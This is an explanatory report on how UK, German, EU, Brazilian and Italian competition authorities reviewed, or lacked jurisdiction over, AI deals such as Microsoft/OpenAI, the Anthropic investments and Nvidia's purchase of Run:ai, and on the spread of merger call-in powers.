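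Microsoft then notified CADE of the Inflection deal, and CADE was due to fast-track its review, according to MLex's *Microsoft-Inflection AI deal set for Brazil CADE fast‑track review*. By mid-July 2026 CADE had cleared the deal without restrictions, according to MLex's *Brazil clears Microsoft-Inflection AI deal after Tribunal required notification*. Brazil showed that a call-in power can reach a company with hardly any local turnover. But the clearance came more than two years after the staff moved. If CADE had found harm, it would have had trouble undoing the deal, since no authority can order people back to their old jobs.

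### What a review in the EU could have added

Nobody has proved that the gap in jurisdiction did any harm. The UK and Brazil reviewed the deal and cleared it, and a full EU review might well have ended the same way. The CMA treated the markets as global, and the Commission would have seen much of the same evidence, such as Microsoft's internal documents and the opinions of rival developers. In July 2024 the Commission took the preliminary view that the deal threatened competition, but it did so without an in-depth investigation.

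A clearance in one country does not bind authorities elsewhere, which assess the effects on their own markets. The CMA decides whether a merger substantially lessens competition in a UK market. It estimated market shares from British web traffic, and Pi may have been more popular in other countries. The ACM wrote that Pi's user base had grown substantially in a short time, and it worried that Microsoft had eliminated an innovative newcomer, leaving Dutch consumers and businesses with fewer options. Its chairman, Martijn Snoep, said an investigation had been necessary because it remained to be seen whether Microsoft's stronger position would reduce choice or innovation in the Netherlands.

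How much was lost depends on which of these concerns is at issue. The loss of Pi would matter in the Netherlands only if the Dutch market differed from the British one in some important way, and neither the Dutch authority nor the Commission published evidence that it did. In Germany, Pi had too few users to give the Federal Cartel Office jurisdiction, so it was unlikely to be an important competitor at the time. Snoep's concern about Microsoft's position is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on Pi's popularity and no authority in the EU investigated it.

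The EU procedure also ended without a reasoned Commission decision to show companies when hiring a team counts as a concentration. The Commission published only a short explanation for the Inflection deal in its September 2024 statement. Olivier Guersent, then the Commission's most senior competition official, argued that reviewers should treat a company's workforce as an asset, according to PYMNTS. Companies have since used the structure of the Inflection deal for much larger deals, including Nvidia's $20 billion arrangement with the chip designer Groq.

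## Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic: partnerships that fell outside merger law

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI developed over several years, unlike its deal with Inflection, whose team moved to Microsoft in March 2024. It began with a $1 billion investment in July 2019 and grew through further payments and rewritten contracts until Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion. Amazon and Google have since made similar arrangements with Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, and Microsoft has a much smaller one with the French developer Mistral. Between 2023 and 2025, authorities in Germany, Brussels and London each looked at one or more of these partnerships and decided that they had no merger to review.

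### How a partner gains influence without buying the company

Training a large model takes a great deal of money and computing power, which young developers usually lack and big cloud companies can supply. In return, the cloud companies gain several kinds of leverage, only some of which comes from owning shares. An investor may have votes, a board seat or a veto. But a company that supplies all of a developer's computing power can delay its research or products by supplying less, even if it owns no shares. A licence may let the partner sell the developer's models and require the developer to get the partner's consent before working with anyone else.

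Such rights build up over years through successive contracts, but the thresholds and deadlines in merger law depend on the date when one company gained a certain degree of power over another. EU law requires lasting control, but German law requires only "material competitive influence".

UK merger law has three levels of control. The lowest is material influence over the other company's policy. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy, and the highest is legal control, normally through a majority of the votes. Moving up a level counts as a new merger, but gaining influence within a level does not. Material influence ranges from modest sway to just short of de facto control, so a partner can become much more powerful without creating a second merger.

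### What Microsoft had in OpenAI

The most detailed public account is the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and investors could earn at most a fixed multiple of their investment, with any excess going to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested in 2019, March 2021, January 2023 ($10 billion) and October 2024, and became the largest investor, but its voting rights covered little more than the usual protections for a financial investor. The first two agreements let it appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreement removed that right.

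The commercial contracts gave Microsoft much more. Azure was the only cloud provider for OpenAI's research, products and API, the interface through which other companies build on its models. Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, though OpenAI kept the same rights and the licence excluded some technology, including anything that amounted to artificial general intelligence. The two companies shared revenue from the technology. The 2023 contract was to run for about eight years.

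### Germany: influence in 2019, substantial activity in 2023

Germany's Federal Cartel Office published its conclusion first, on 15 November 2023, in *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control*. The office had examined whether the companies' link was a concentration and, if so, whether the deal met the transaction-value threshold.

The office assumed that Microsoft had gained material competitive influence over OpenAI in 2019, or at the latest when the companies deepened their partnership in 2021. But OpenAI had no substantial activity in Germany until 2023, so Microsoft did not have to notify either investment.

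The remaining question was whether Microsoft had to notify its $10 billion investment in OpenAI of January 2023, made after the release of ChatGPT. Under German law, a company that strengthens an existing link may have to notify again. The Federal Cartel Office examined how the contracts and economic terms had developed and concluded that the link had not deepened in a way that mattered for competition.

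The test concerns influence, so money that buys a larger share of future profits without any more say does not count. This step is the easiest to dispute, since an investor that puts in ten times its original stake would usually expect something for it, but the CMA took the same view. After Microsoft sent it a briefing note on 1 February 2023, the CMA decided not to investigate, because Microsoft had probably had material influence since 2019 and the new agreements had not changed that.

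Under the German finding, the companies do not count as affiliated, so the ordinary rules on agreements between independent firms apply to their cooperation. Andreas Mundt, president of the German competition office, said the office would have to re-examine the partnership if Microsoft increased its influence.

### The European Commission: no lasting control

The European Commission had to meet the highest standard for jurisdiction. In May 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that the Commission saw no need for a formal investigation because Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI fell short of the definition of a takeover. Vestager said the following month that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI on a lasting basis. The contracts support this, since Microsoft had no board seat and the nonprofit owned the company that managed OpenAI. Because the partnership was not a concentration, the Commission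 could not review it under merger law, whatever OpenAI's European turnover.

### The UK: did Microsoft move up a level?

Two days after the German announcement, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Microsoft hired him on 19 November and offered a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted one. A large majority of the staff threatened to accept unless the board brought him back and resigned. By the evening of 21 November, OpenAI had announced his return and a largely new board.

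The CMA thought that Microsoft might have played an important part in this episode, and that this might show it had control over OpenAI. On 8 December 2023 it invited comments. Its main worry was that Microsoft could restrict access to OpenAI's models, which many regarded as the best available, for rivals in markets where Microsoft was already strong, such as cloud computing and office software.

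Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. This did not hurt its case, because the CMA could no longer act on influence acquired that long ago, and only a later move to de facto control would be a new merger. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence, but in September 2024 it gave the CMA a different account, about Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs. The CMA redacted the description of those inputs from the published decision.

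The CMA concluded that Microsoft had influenced the events of November 2023 but had not driven them. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for reasons unconnected with Microsoft, which had less than an hour's notice before the public announcement. He might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's executives and staff organised the petition that pressured the board. Microsoft had a say in choosing the new board only through Altman, and its role was not decisive.

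The companies' everyday dealings were stronger evidence of control. Microsoft's hold on computing power had limited how OpenAI could sell its models and work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023 OpenAI raised with Microsoft a possible collaboration with a software company that competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But OpenAI also made a deal with Apple, to which Microsoft seems not to have objected, and launched a business version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's customers.

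OpenAI was also becoming less dependent on Microsoft while the CMA was investigating. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from a group that included Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and got a $4.4 billion credit line from banks. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up part of its exclusivity. It kept its exclusivity over OpenAI's API but had only a right of first refusal on other new capacity, and OpenAI could build data centres with other partners through its Stargate project.

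On 5 March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI's policy but did not control it, so no merger had taken place. It had formally launched the inquiry only the day before, after almost 15 months of preliminary work. The CMA assessed the partnership as it then stood and gave particular weight to recent changes, so the case for control may have been stronger in 2023. Outsiders cannot judge how close the case was because parts of the decision are redacted.

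Critics could also point to the timing. The CMA made the decision weeks after the government unexpectedly replaced its chair, and the campaign group Foxglove criticised the decision, according to National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*. Joel Bamford, the CMA's executive director for mergers, stressed that the decision was about jurisdiction and did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

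### Four British decisions compared

The CMA had already closed three other partnership cases, each for a somewhat different reason. It removed the size of Google's investment in Anthropic from its published decision, but Verdict reports that Google committed $2 billion in 2023.

| Partnership and date of decision | Amount invested | Control test | Size tests | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
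| Microsoft/Mistral, 17 May 2024 | €15 million | Material influence: no | Not needed | Control |
| Amazon/Anthropic, 27 September 2024 | $4 billion | Material influence: left open | Turnover too low; no category with a 25% share | Size and UK activity |
| Alphabet/Anthropic, 19 November 2024 | $2 billion committed in 2023 | Material influence: no | Turnover too low; share of supply left open | Control |
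| Microsoft/OpenAI, 5 March 2025 | Over $13 billion | Move from material influence to de facto control: no | Not needed | No new level of control |

Microsoft's partnership with Mistral was the easiest case. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), Microsoft had bought convertible bonds that would convert into less than 1 percent of Mistral's shares, and it had no board seat or special veto. Mistral had also agreed to use Azure and to offer its models there. The CMA said such contracts can give material influence only if they make the developer so dependent that the supplier can influence its commercial policy, for instance by locking it in through exclusivity or by limiting how it sells its technology. Mistral bought most of its computing power elsewhere and sold its models through several other platforms.

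This test is sensible in principle, but it sets no numerical thresholds. MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* included the criticism that the test was so broad that it cast suspicion on almost any investment by a large technology company in an AI developer, and that it might discourage such investment. The CMA had, for example, made formal enquiries about a €15 million stake in a company with a few dozen employees.

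The two Anthropic cases are similar but hard to compare. Amazon and Google both held non-voting shares or notes convertible into them, supplied computing power, distributed Anthropic's models, and had the right to consult with and advise its management on significant business issues. In *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA did not decide whether these terms gave Amazon material influence, because the deal met neither of the other jurisdictional tests. Anthropic's UK turnover was below the old threshold of £70 million, and after trying various categories the CMA could not find one in which the two companies had a combined share of 25 percent.

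With Google, the share of supply test was more likely to be met, since Gemini and Claude were two of the leading models. In *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA left that question open too and decided the case on influence. Google's right to be consulted carried less weight because other investors had similar rights and might want different things. Most of the contact the CMA found between the two companies was technical. Anthropic also appeared to have arranged its supplies to avoid depending on one company, with Amazon as its main cloud provider.

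The CMA therefore counted Amazon's involvement as evidence that Google lacked influence over Anthropic, without having to decide how much influence Amazon had. Having two large partners probably protects a developer's independence from either. But reviewing one investor at a time cannot show whether the partnerships together weaken competition between the developer and its backers.

The Google case also shows how little an authority may know about a partnership. Google's rights were in a side letter that the companies first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of them on 18 April 2024, and only because it was looking into Amazon. The CMA can still review a secret deal, because the four-month deadline starts only when the facts come out, but the deal may go unnoticed unless someone asks about it.

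The Amazon case might go further today under the hybrid test if Amazon's share of supply in some category is large enough, since Anthropic's British customers would probably satisfy the rest of the test. The CMA would then have to answer the question about influence that it left open in 2024.

### The timing problem

When Microsoft first gained influence over OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. The CMA's merger intelligence staff saw no reason to investigate, because AI was at a much earlier stage. The German office would have had no jurisdiction then either. By 2023 OpenAI had become important in both countries, but Microsoft had gained its influence years earlier, so the German office had nothing new to review and the British deadline had long passed.

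Any authority with similar rules would have the same difficulty. The law requires the partner to have influence over the developer at the same time as the developer is active locally. In AI, the cloud contracts usually come before that activity, because without them the developer has no model to sell. Once the model sells, the partner doesn't need to acquire anything else.

A low bar for influence can make this problem worse. British and German law treat gaining modest influence as a merger, so in both countries the only event that clearly qualified happened before anyone could review it. Under EU law, Microsoft has not yet carried out a concentration, because it has not gained lasting control of OpenAI. If it gained that control now, the Commission could review it as a first concentration, provided OpenAI's sales met the EU thresholds by then.

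A review in 2019 might not have helped. The CMA's later concerns depended on OpenAI having leading models and on Microsoft building them into its software. Neither had happened by 2019, so an authority would have had to predict ChatGPT. It would probably have cleared the investment, which would have made it harder to return to the same transaction. A review would have been more useful in 2023, when the authorities could see what OpenAI had become, but by then the legal test was only whether Microsoft's influence had grown. The German government cited the Federal Cartel Office's inability to review this partnership as a reason for its bill to count expected future activity, according to A&O Shearman's *German Merger Control Amendments* (2026).

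### What could reopen these cases

Both national authorities could look at the partnership again, the German office if the link between Microsoft and OpenAI strengthens, and the CMA if Microsoft moves to de facto or legal control. OpenAI's level of local activity would no longer be much of an obstacle. Its worldwide revenue was about $3.5 billion in 2024, and less than 4 percent of that from UK customers would have been enough to exceed the current £100 million threshold.

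In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to restructure its business as a public benefit corporation, a company with ordinary shares that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The CMA did not assess the plan in its decision because nobody yet knew how large Microsoft's stake would be or what rights would come with it. OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, and Microsoft received about 27 percent of the new company.

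Microsoft's 27 percent stake in OpenAI is not enough by itself to bring the partnership under UK merger law. Stakes of that size often confer material influence, but Microsoft already had that, and the nonprofit still controls OpenAI's board. In the same agreement, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing capacity, which reduces its leverage.

The question is less settled under German law, which treats reaching 25 percent of a company's capital or votes as a concentration in itself. If the companies already have a link, however, the transaction counts only if it substantially strengthens that link. Microsoft had a claim to a similar or larger share of OpenAI's profits before the change, and lawyers could reasonably differ on whether ordinary shares are substantially stronger than that claim.

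When other investors put money into OpenAI, Microsoft's share and OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft both fall, as the CMA found with the 2024 round. But a new investor may acquire material influence for the first time, which would be a new merger with its own deadline. An existing partner that does not already have material influence can also acquire it by investing more. Amazon announced a further $4 billion for Anthropic in November 2024, eight weeks after the CMA had closed its case, and the earlier decision covered only the first $4 billion.

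### The UK's plan to narrow its tests

In *Refining our competition regime* (2026), a consultation that ran from 20 January to 31 March, the British government's Department for Business and Trade proposed limiting both tests that decided these cases. At present the CMA may measure a share of supply by value, cost, price, quantity, capacity or number of workers, "or some other criterion, of whatever nature". The government would delete the last phrase, according to Latham & Watkins' *UK Government Consults on Significant Legislative Changes to Merger Control Regime* (2026). It would also replace the open-ended set of factors for material influence with a complete list.

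The change to the share of supply test matters because the CMA relies heavily on the test. It was the basis for jurisdiction in over three-quarters of first-phase merger cases in the last three years, according to Paul Weiss' *UK Government Consults on Sweeping Reforms to the Mergers and Markets Regimes*. The change would probably have little effect on AI deals. Visits to a chatbot's website, which the CMA counted in the Inflection case, could qualify as a quantity, and supply contracts and financial dependence are already among the usual signs of material influence. But the CMA would lose the freedom to look for unfamiliar kinds of influence, as it did with Google and Anthropic, where it found none.

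The law firm Cleary Gottlieb told the government that the proposals were a step in the right direction but did not go far enough. It said the CMA had stretched its tests to reach deals with minimal connection to the UK, which made companies less confident that British merger control was predictable and fair. UK Private Capital, which represents investors, considered the closed lists an improvement but would prefer a test based on market share, as in other countries. Another law firm, Davis Polk, pointed out that the broad factors for material influence would not change.

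The consumer group Which? (2026) found too little evidence for several proposals across the whole consultation. The CMA welcomed the proposals as specific refinements, but warned that more fundamental changes were unnecessary and could create uncertainty.

The CMA declined jurisdiction over all four AI partnerships, which gives little support to the claim that it asserts too much power to review deals. But it took almost 15 months to do so for OpenAI, and companies had no fixed rule for predicting the outcome. A market share test would be easier to apply. It would also have made the Inflection review much harder to justify, because the CMA could reach that deal only because it had flexibility in choosing the category and measure.

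The government announced a Competition Reform Bill in the King's Speech of 13 May 2026 (Giles and Daniels, 2026, *Pushing ahead*). The law firm Osborne Clarke reported that the government was still analysing responses to its proposals, which were to feed into the bill, and that several of the proposals had drawn highly critical feedback. The Starmer government, which proposed the changes, has since left office, and at the end of October 2026 the Department for Business and Trade was still analysing the feedback.

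## Nvidia and Run:ai: a national call-in power used to bring a deal to Brussels

In September 2024, the Illumina ruling led seven national authorities to withdraw their requests for a review of Microsoft's Inflection deal. Later that month, Italy asked the Commission to review another AI deal, Nvidia's purchase of the Israeli start-up Run:ai.

According to *Nvidia/Run:AI referral*, a commentary by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, Run:ai's revenue was negligible and the companies had no duty to notify the deal in any EU country. But Italy's competition authority, the Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato (AGCM), has a call-in power: it can order companies to notify a below-threshold deal that it thinks may harm competition. The AGCM called in the deal and then referred it to the European Commission under Article 22 of the Merger Regulation. The Commission cleared it without conditions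 on 20 December 2024, but Nvidia is still asking an EU court to annul the Commission's decision to take the case.

### The deal and the Commission's review

Nvidia is the main supplier of graphics processing units (GPUs) for data centres, the chips that most AI developers use to train and run their models. Run:ai makes software that schedules work across large groups of these chips, in a customer's own data centre or in the cloud, so that customers get more computing out of them. The companies had worked together since 2020, according to Wolters Kluwer's legal blog post *The Italian Competition Authority refers to the Commission the Nvidia-Run:ai acquisition*. Nvidia announced the purchase in April 2024, according to Silicon Republic's *EU investigates Nvidia acquisition of Run:ai over competition risk* (2024), and the price was $700 million.

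The AGCM sent its request to Brussels on 30 September, less than four weeks after the Illumina ruling. The Commission accepted it on 31 October, stating that the deal threatened to significantly affect competition in the markets where the two companies were active, according to ANSA's *EU to assess Nvidia's acquisition of Run:ai* (2024). Nvidia could not complete the purchase during the review. It notified the Commission of the deal on 15 November, and the Commission decided 25 working days later, the normal deadline for clearing a deal or opening an in-depth investigation.

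Nvidia and Run:ai did not compete with each other, so the Commission looked at whether Nvidia could use one product to damage the other's rivals. Because chips and scheduling software have to be compatible, Nvidia could have made its chips work badly with rival software, or made Run:ai's software work badly with rival chips.

EU Reporter's *Commission approves acquisition of Run:ai by NVIDIA* reproduces the Commission's reasons for rejecting both possibilities. The Commission found that Nvidia probably had a dominant position in the world market for discrete data-centre GPUs. But customers widely use tools that keep these chips compatible with different software, so Nvidia had neither the technical ability nor the incentive to shut rival software out. The most convincing evidence is that Run:ai's competitors, the companies Nvidia would have harmed, confirmed that such tools were available.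 On rival chips, the Commission found that Run:ai did not have a significant position in scheduling software, and that customers had credible alternatives with similarly advanced features or could write their own.

Wolters Kluwer's post raised a different concern, that Nvidia might have wanted to shelve Run:ai's software. Software that gets more work out of each chip can make Nvidia's chips more attractive, but it also lets customers buy fewer of them. The Commission did not discuss that motive in its announcement. But its finding on alternatives largely answers the concern, because Nvidia could not make customers buy more chips by shelving one program among several.

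The Commission said publicly on 31 October that the deal threatened competition, and seven weeks later it found no problem. The two statements are compatible because Article 22 requires only a preliminary view before the Commission accepts a case. But a call-in followed by a referral can delay a harmless deal by months. The Nvidia deal took about eight months from announcement to clearance, although the US Justice Department was also investigating it, so the European process may not have been the only cause of the delay.

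### How Italy's call-in power works

Italy's parliament added the call-in power to the country's competition law in 2022. The AGCM's *Notice on the Enforcement of Article 16(1-bis) of Law 287* (2024) contains the authority's rules for using it. A case proceeds as follows:

1. The transaction must be a concentration that does not meet Italy's ordinary notification thresholds. These require a certain combined Italian turnover for all the parties, and a smaller individual turnover for at least two of them. The individual figure was €35 million in March 2024, according to the AGCM's *Edizione speciale* (2024).
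2. The parties must meet one of those two thresholds, or have more than €5 billion of worldwide turnover between them.
3. The AGCM must find concrete risks to competition in the Italian market or a significant part of it. In doing so it takes into account possible harm to the growth of small, innovative companies.
4. No more than six months may have passed since the companies completed the deal.
5. If the AGCM then orders the companies to notify, they have 30 days to do so and otherwise face fines.
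6. The AGCM reviews the deal itself or asks the Commission to do so under Article 22.

Nvidia met the size condition on its own revenue, which was about $61 billion worldwide in the financial year that ended in January 2024. Every other large technology company would also meet it easily. The condition protects small buyers from a call-in, but it does not require the target to have sales in Italy or elsewhere. In a deal like this one, the connection to Italy therefore depends entirely on the AGCM finding a risk there.

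According to Wolters Kluwer's post, the AGCM has explained that turnover can be a poor guide to a company's importance when the target is a start-up with significant competitive potential that does not yet earn much, an important innovator, or a company doing potentially important research. The AGCM considers that a deal can affect Italy even if the parties have no turnover there, as long as there is a significant connection, such as Italians using a free digital service or research that matters to the Italian market.

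This list closely resembles the Commission's withdrawn 2021 guidance on referrals. The AGCM has a much better legal basis for using such criteria, because a legislature gave it the power to review these deals.

The Italian rules also give companies somewhat more certainty than the 2021 guidance did. The six-month limit is set by statute, while the one in the guidance was only a general rule. Companies can also ask the AGCM beforehand whether it might call in their deal, an option it introduced after a public consultation, according to Bird & Bird's *AGCM adotta la Comunicazione relativa alle operazioni di concentrazione sottosoglia* (2022). But the six months begin only at completion, so the AGCM could still call in Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, which had been announced several months earlier but not yet completed.

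The AGCM called in ten deals between 2023 and early 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Driving uncertainty*. It cleared two only after the companies agreed to changes, and the parties abandoned another. Three interventions in ten is a high rate for merger control, where most filings pass after a routine check, but it is to be expected when an authority uses a power only on deals it already suspects. Run:ai was the only one of the ten that the AGCM referred to the Commission.

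The AGCM can use the power only if a transaction is a concentration, so it would still have to show that a licence combined with hiring, as in the Inflection case, amounted to one. It also has to hear about the deal. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest online platforms, called gatekeepers, to tell the Commission about planned acquisitions in the digital sector, and the Commission passes this information to the member states. Nvidia was not a designated gatekeeper, but it had publicly announced its purchase of Run:ai.

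### Nvidia's case against the referral

On 10 January 2025, Nvidia asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision of 31 October 2024 to accept Italy's request. Nvidia already had clearance to buy Run:ai, which the case cannot affect. It told the court that the Commission's approach affected all its present and future transactions. Nvidia buys and invests in many AI start-ups, so it has an interest in knowing which of these deals the Commission can review.

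The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-15/25* (2025) summarises Nvidia's two pleas, as EU procedure calls the grounds of a lawsuit. In the first, Nvidia argues that the Commission misinterpreted Article 22 and breached the Illumina judgment. The deal was below the EU's thresholds and those of every member state, and Italy could reach it only through what Nvidia describes as "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers". According to Nvidia, the Commission violated four general principles of EU law by accepting such a request:

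- institutional balance, which requires each EU institution to stay within the powers that the treaties give it;
- legal certainty;
- proportionality;
- equal treatment.

Nvidia adds that the history, context and purpose of Article 22 all point against such referrals, and that courts should interpret exceptions narrowly.

The General Court heard the case on 11 and 12 March 2026 (MLex, *Nvidia fighting EU Commission review of Run:ai deal at court this week*, 2026). Nvidia's lawyers called the referral another "unlawful attempt" by the Commission to expand its powers "without legislative intervention" (Boyce, *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an ‘unlawful attempt’ to expand EU's merger powers, judges told*, 2026). The Commission maintains that it can accept referrals based on "qualitative" call-in powers, which depend on an assessment of a deal's likely effects rather than on fixed figures. When it cleared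 the deal, it said that the companies had notified it in Italy "as required by the Italian Competition Act". On this view, Italy had jurisdiction over Run:ai under its own law, which is all the Illumina judgment requires.

Both sides can cite that judgment. Unlike the countries that referred Grail, Italy had the power to review the deal itself. If the Commission had refused the case, the AGCM could have continued alone, so the referral changed only who reviewed the deal. The court had said that member states could lower their thresholds, which would also let them refer more deals.

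Nvidia's strongest argument draws on the court's reasoning about legal certainty, because companies cannot check in advance whether the AGCM will see a "concrete risk". The court had also considered 30 informal notifications too many to expect of a worried buyer. Eleven European countries now have call-in powers, so a cautious buyer may still have to approach eleven authorities.

This uncertainty is difficult for Nvidia because it comes from national law. Even if the General Court annulled the referral, Italy could go on calling in deals under the same criteria. Boyce (2026) reported in *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in* that the judges asked at the hearing why Nvidia had not contested the Italian call-in before the national courts.

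The question matters because EU courts review the acts of EU institutions, while Italian courts review those of the AGCM. A company that let the Italian order stand will find it harder to argue before the EU courts that Italy had no proper basis for its request. Nvidia could reply that it doesn't need to dispute Italy's right to review the deal, because it objects to the Commission taking the deal over. That reply is sound on the interpretation of Article 22, but it makes the complaint about loosely defined Italian powers less relevant.

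Nvidia's second plea is that Italy requested the referral too late. Italy made its request on 30 September, which met the deadline of 15 working days only if the period began on or after 9 September. If a notification made in response to a call-in starts the period, the national authority in effect controls its own deadline. If the period starts when the authority knows enough about a deal to assess it, a call-in could easily come too late for a referral, because the authority already needs substantial information to find a concrete risk. A ruling for Nvidia on this point would leave call-in referrals lawful but require authorities to act much faster.

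The US technology lobby group Chamber of Progress is supporting Nvidia in the case, according to *Nvidia gets backing from Chamber of Progress in EU court battle* (Boyce and Crofts, 2025). Norway, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy, Greece, Spain, France, Latvia and Portugal are supporting the Commission. Italy, Latvia and Norway have call-in powers, and all the other countries except Spain are considering them.

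In early December 2026, almost nine months after the hearing, the General Court had not yet ruled. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law, as Illumina did successfully.

### What the Commission can do in the meantime

Teresa Ribera, Vestager's successor as EU competition commissioner, responded to the Run:ai case by stressing that member states' referrals were important for the Commission's ability to check problematic deals, according to Weil's *Catch me if you can*. Yet by mid-2026 the Commission had accepted no other below-threshold referral based on a call-in power, Weil reported in a later update. The law firm found this unsurprising with the court case pending.

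A defeat for the Commission would not free companies from call-ins. Geoffrey Gray, one of the three members of Ireland's Competition and Consumer Protection Commission, told a conference in June 2026 that it would create a "huge headache" (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*). Several national authorities could then review the same deal at different times, because none of them could refer it to Brussels. Gray speaks for an authority with a call-in power, but his point is fair. A company that objects to uncertainty may prefer one review by the Commission to several national ones. Multiple national reviews of the same deal would still be rare as long as authorities use their call-in powers as seldom as they have so far.

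Luxembourg can still refer small deals to the Commission without a call-in, because it has no merger control. The General Court confirmed this in July 2025 in a case brought by the Luxembourg brewer Brasserie Nationale and the drinks distributor Munhowen, which have appealed. In principle, Luxembourg could refer the purchase of an AI start-up on the ground that the relevant market covers the whole EU.

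Luxembourg has shown no wish to refer deals without a clear local connection, according to Weil. It plans to adopt a merger law that includes a call-in power, and its referrals of small deals will then raise the same legal question as Italy's.

Portugal and Spain require companies to notify some deals based on market share, so they can have jurisdiction even when the target has modest sales. In April 2026, Portugal tried to refer one such deal to the Commission, and Spain and Italy joined the request. The logistics company Vanderlande had bought Siemens Logistics, which makes baggage-handling systems for airports, for €300 million, and had completed the purchase outside the US in May 2025. A German competitor, Beumer, had lobbied for a referral. The Commission refused because the companies had completed the deal more than a year earlier. The refusal matches the withdrawn 2021 guidance. It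 suggests that a member state that discovers an AI deal late cannot count on the Commission to review it, even if that state clearly has jurisdiction.

Nvidia would also have been a plausible target for an abuse-of-dominance case under the Towercast judgment, because the Commission found that it was probably dominant in data-centre GPUs. But these cases can take years. In November 2025 the French authority became the first to fine a company for abusing its dominance through a merger that nobody had notified. It fined the medical booking company Doctolib €50,000 for buying its rival Mon Docteur in 2018. The sum was largely symbolic because the law had been unclear at the time.

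### The spread of call-in laws

By June 2026, nine EU member states had a call-in power: Sweden (since 1997), Lithuania (since 2004), Bulgaria, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Slovenia. Iceland and Norway also had one. Belgium, Cyprus, Czechia, Finland, France, Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Portugal, Romania and Slovakia were considering one. These lists come from the competition authorities. Weil also counts nine member states but includes Cyprus instead of Bulgaria.

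Germany is in neither group. According to A&O Shearman, the country has begun to reconsider its long-standing opposition to call-ins. The law firm Clifford Chance expects Germany to keep to a threshold based on the price of a deal, which the government wants to extend.

Call-in laws differ in how well they cover small targets. Sweden's power applies only if the companies' turnover exceeds 1 billion kronor. When the Swedish authority wanted to examine a merger of two media-monitoring companies below that amount, it had to use the rules against anticompetitive conduct, and it closed the investigation in November 2025 without taking action. A turnover requirement in a call-in law can thus leave open part of the gap the law was meant to close. Italy's law is better suited to a large company's purchase of a start-up because the buyer can meet the turnover requirement alone.

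Few authorities outside Italy have used the power much. Gray said nearly all the other countries had called in only one merger. Denmark first used its power in August 2025, on Uber's completed purchase of the owner of the taxi company Dantaxi. The next day it called in a planned merger of two medical suppliers. Ireland followed in March 2026, calling in the healthcare company Uniphar's planned purchase of TouchStore, a software company.

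Gray defended call-ins as "pro-business" because they allow countries to raise their ordinary thresholds. Ireland's authority reviewed about 100 mergers in 2025, many of which had very little effect on competition. Under higher thresholds planned for 1 July 2026, about half of them would no longer need review. Raising thresholds in exchange for a call-in power is reasonable if the authority uses the power sparingly, because many companies avoid a filing and only a few face a review they could not have predicted. Those few are more likely to be start-ups and their buyers than local family firms.

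### The authorities' joint statement and its critics

On 23 June 2026 the European Competition Network, which links the Commission and the national authorities of the member states, endorsed call-ins in a joint statement. In it the European Competition Network (2026) called them "an appropriate, useful and effective tool" but stopped short of telling countries to adopt them. It recommended several limits for those that do:

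- An authority should call in a deal only if no other national threshold covers it and if it could, on first examination, have material anticompetitive effects in that country.
- Legislators may add further conditions for the sake of legal certainty. These could be present or foreseeable local activity, local effects, or thresholds based on turnover, price or market share.
- The law should in principle set a fixed period for using the power. The authorities cite Italy's six months as an example.
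- Countries should strongly consider whether they also need guidance, voluntary notification or consultations, so that companies can judge the risk for themselves.

The reference to foreseeable activity matters for AI companies because a condition limited to present activity would exclude many start-ups that have not launched a product in the country, even if they are likely to be active there the next year.

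China shows why the time limit matters. According to A&O Shearman, its competition authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation, called in a pharmaceutical merger six years after completion and ordered the companies to undo it. The authority has also called in two foreign technology deals, Synopsys's purchase of the engineering-software company Ansys and Keysight's purchase of the network-testing company Spirent, and cleared both only with remedies.

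As evidence that call-ins have proved useful, the European authorities listed five cases:

| Country and year | Sector | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania, 2021 | Online ticket sales | Prohibited |
| Iceland, 2021 | Medical imaging | Prohibited |
| Lithuania, 2022 | Maintenance and repair of lifting equipment | Cleared with remedies |
| Italy, 2024 | Cement and concrete | Cleared with remedies |
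| Iceland, 2024 | Fibre network | Abandoned by the companies |

Clifford Chance's *ECN issues Joint Statement on the implementation of merger call-in mechanisms* calls this a relatively modest body of evidence. It objects that the authorities do not mention how often they have called in a deal and then closed the review without intervening, a figure needed to judge whether the power is proportionate. The Italian record partly provides that figure, since seven of the ten deals there had ended in neither remedies nor abandonment. The authorities' list does not include Run:ai.

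Another weakness is that all five cases concern established services or materials, mostly in small or local markets where a merger between two neighbouring firms can leave customers with little choice. They are good evidence that fixed thresholds miss harmful local mergers. But the authorities also cite takeovers of start-ups, including killer acquisitions, as a reason for call-ins, and they have no example of a call-in stopping a harmful one.

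Clifford Chance also criticises the authorities for not defining a material anticompetitive effect and for proposing neither a common time limit nor common procedural safeguards. Companies with deals in several countries will therefore face different rules in each.
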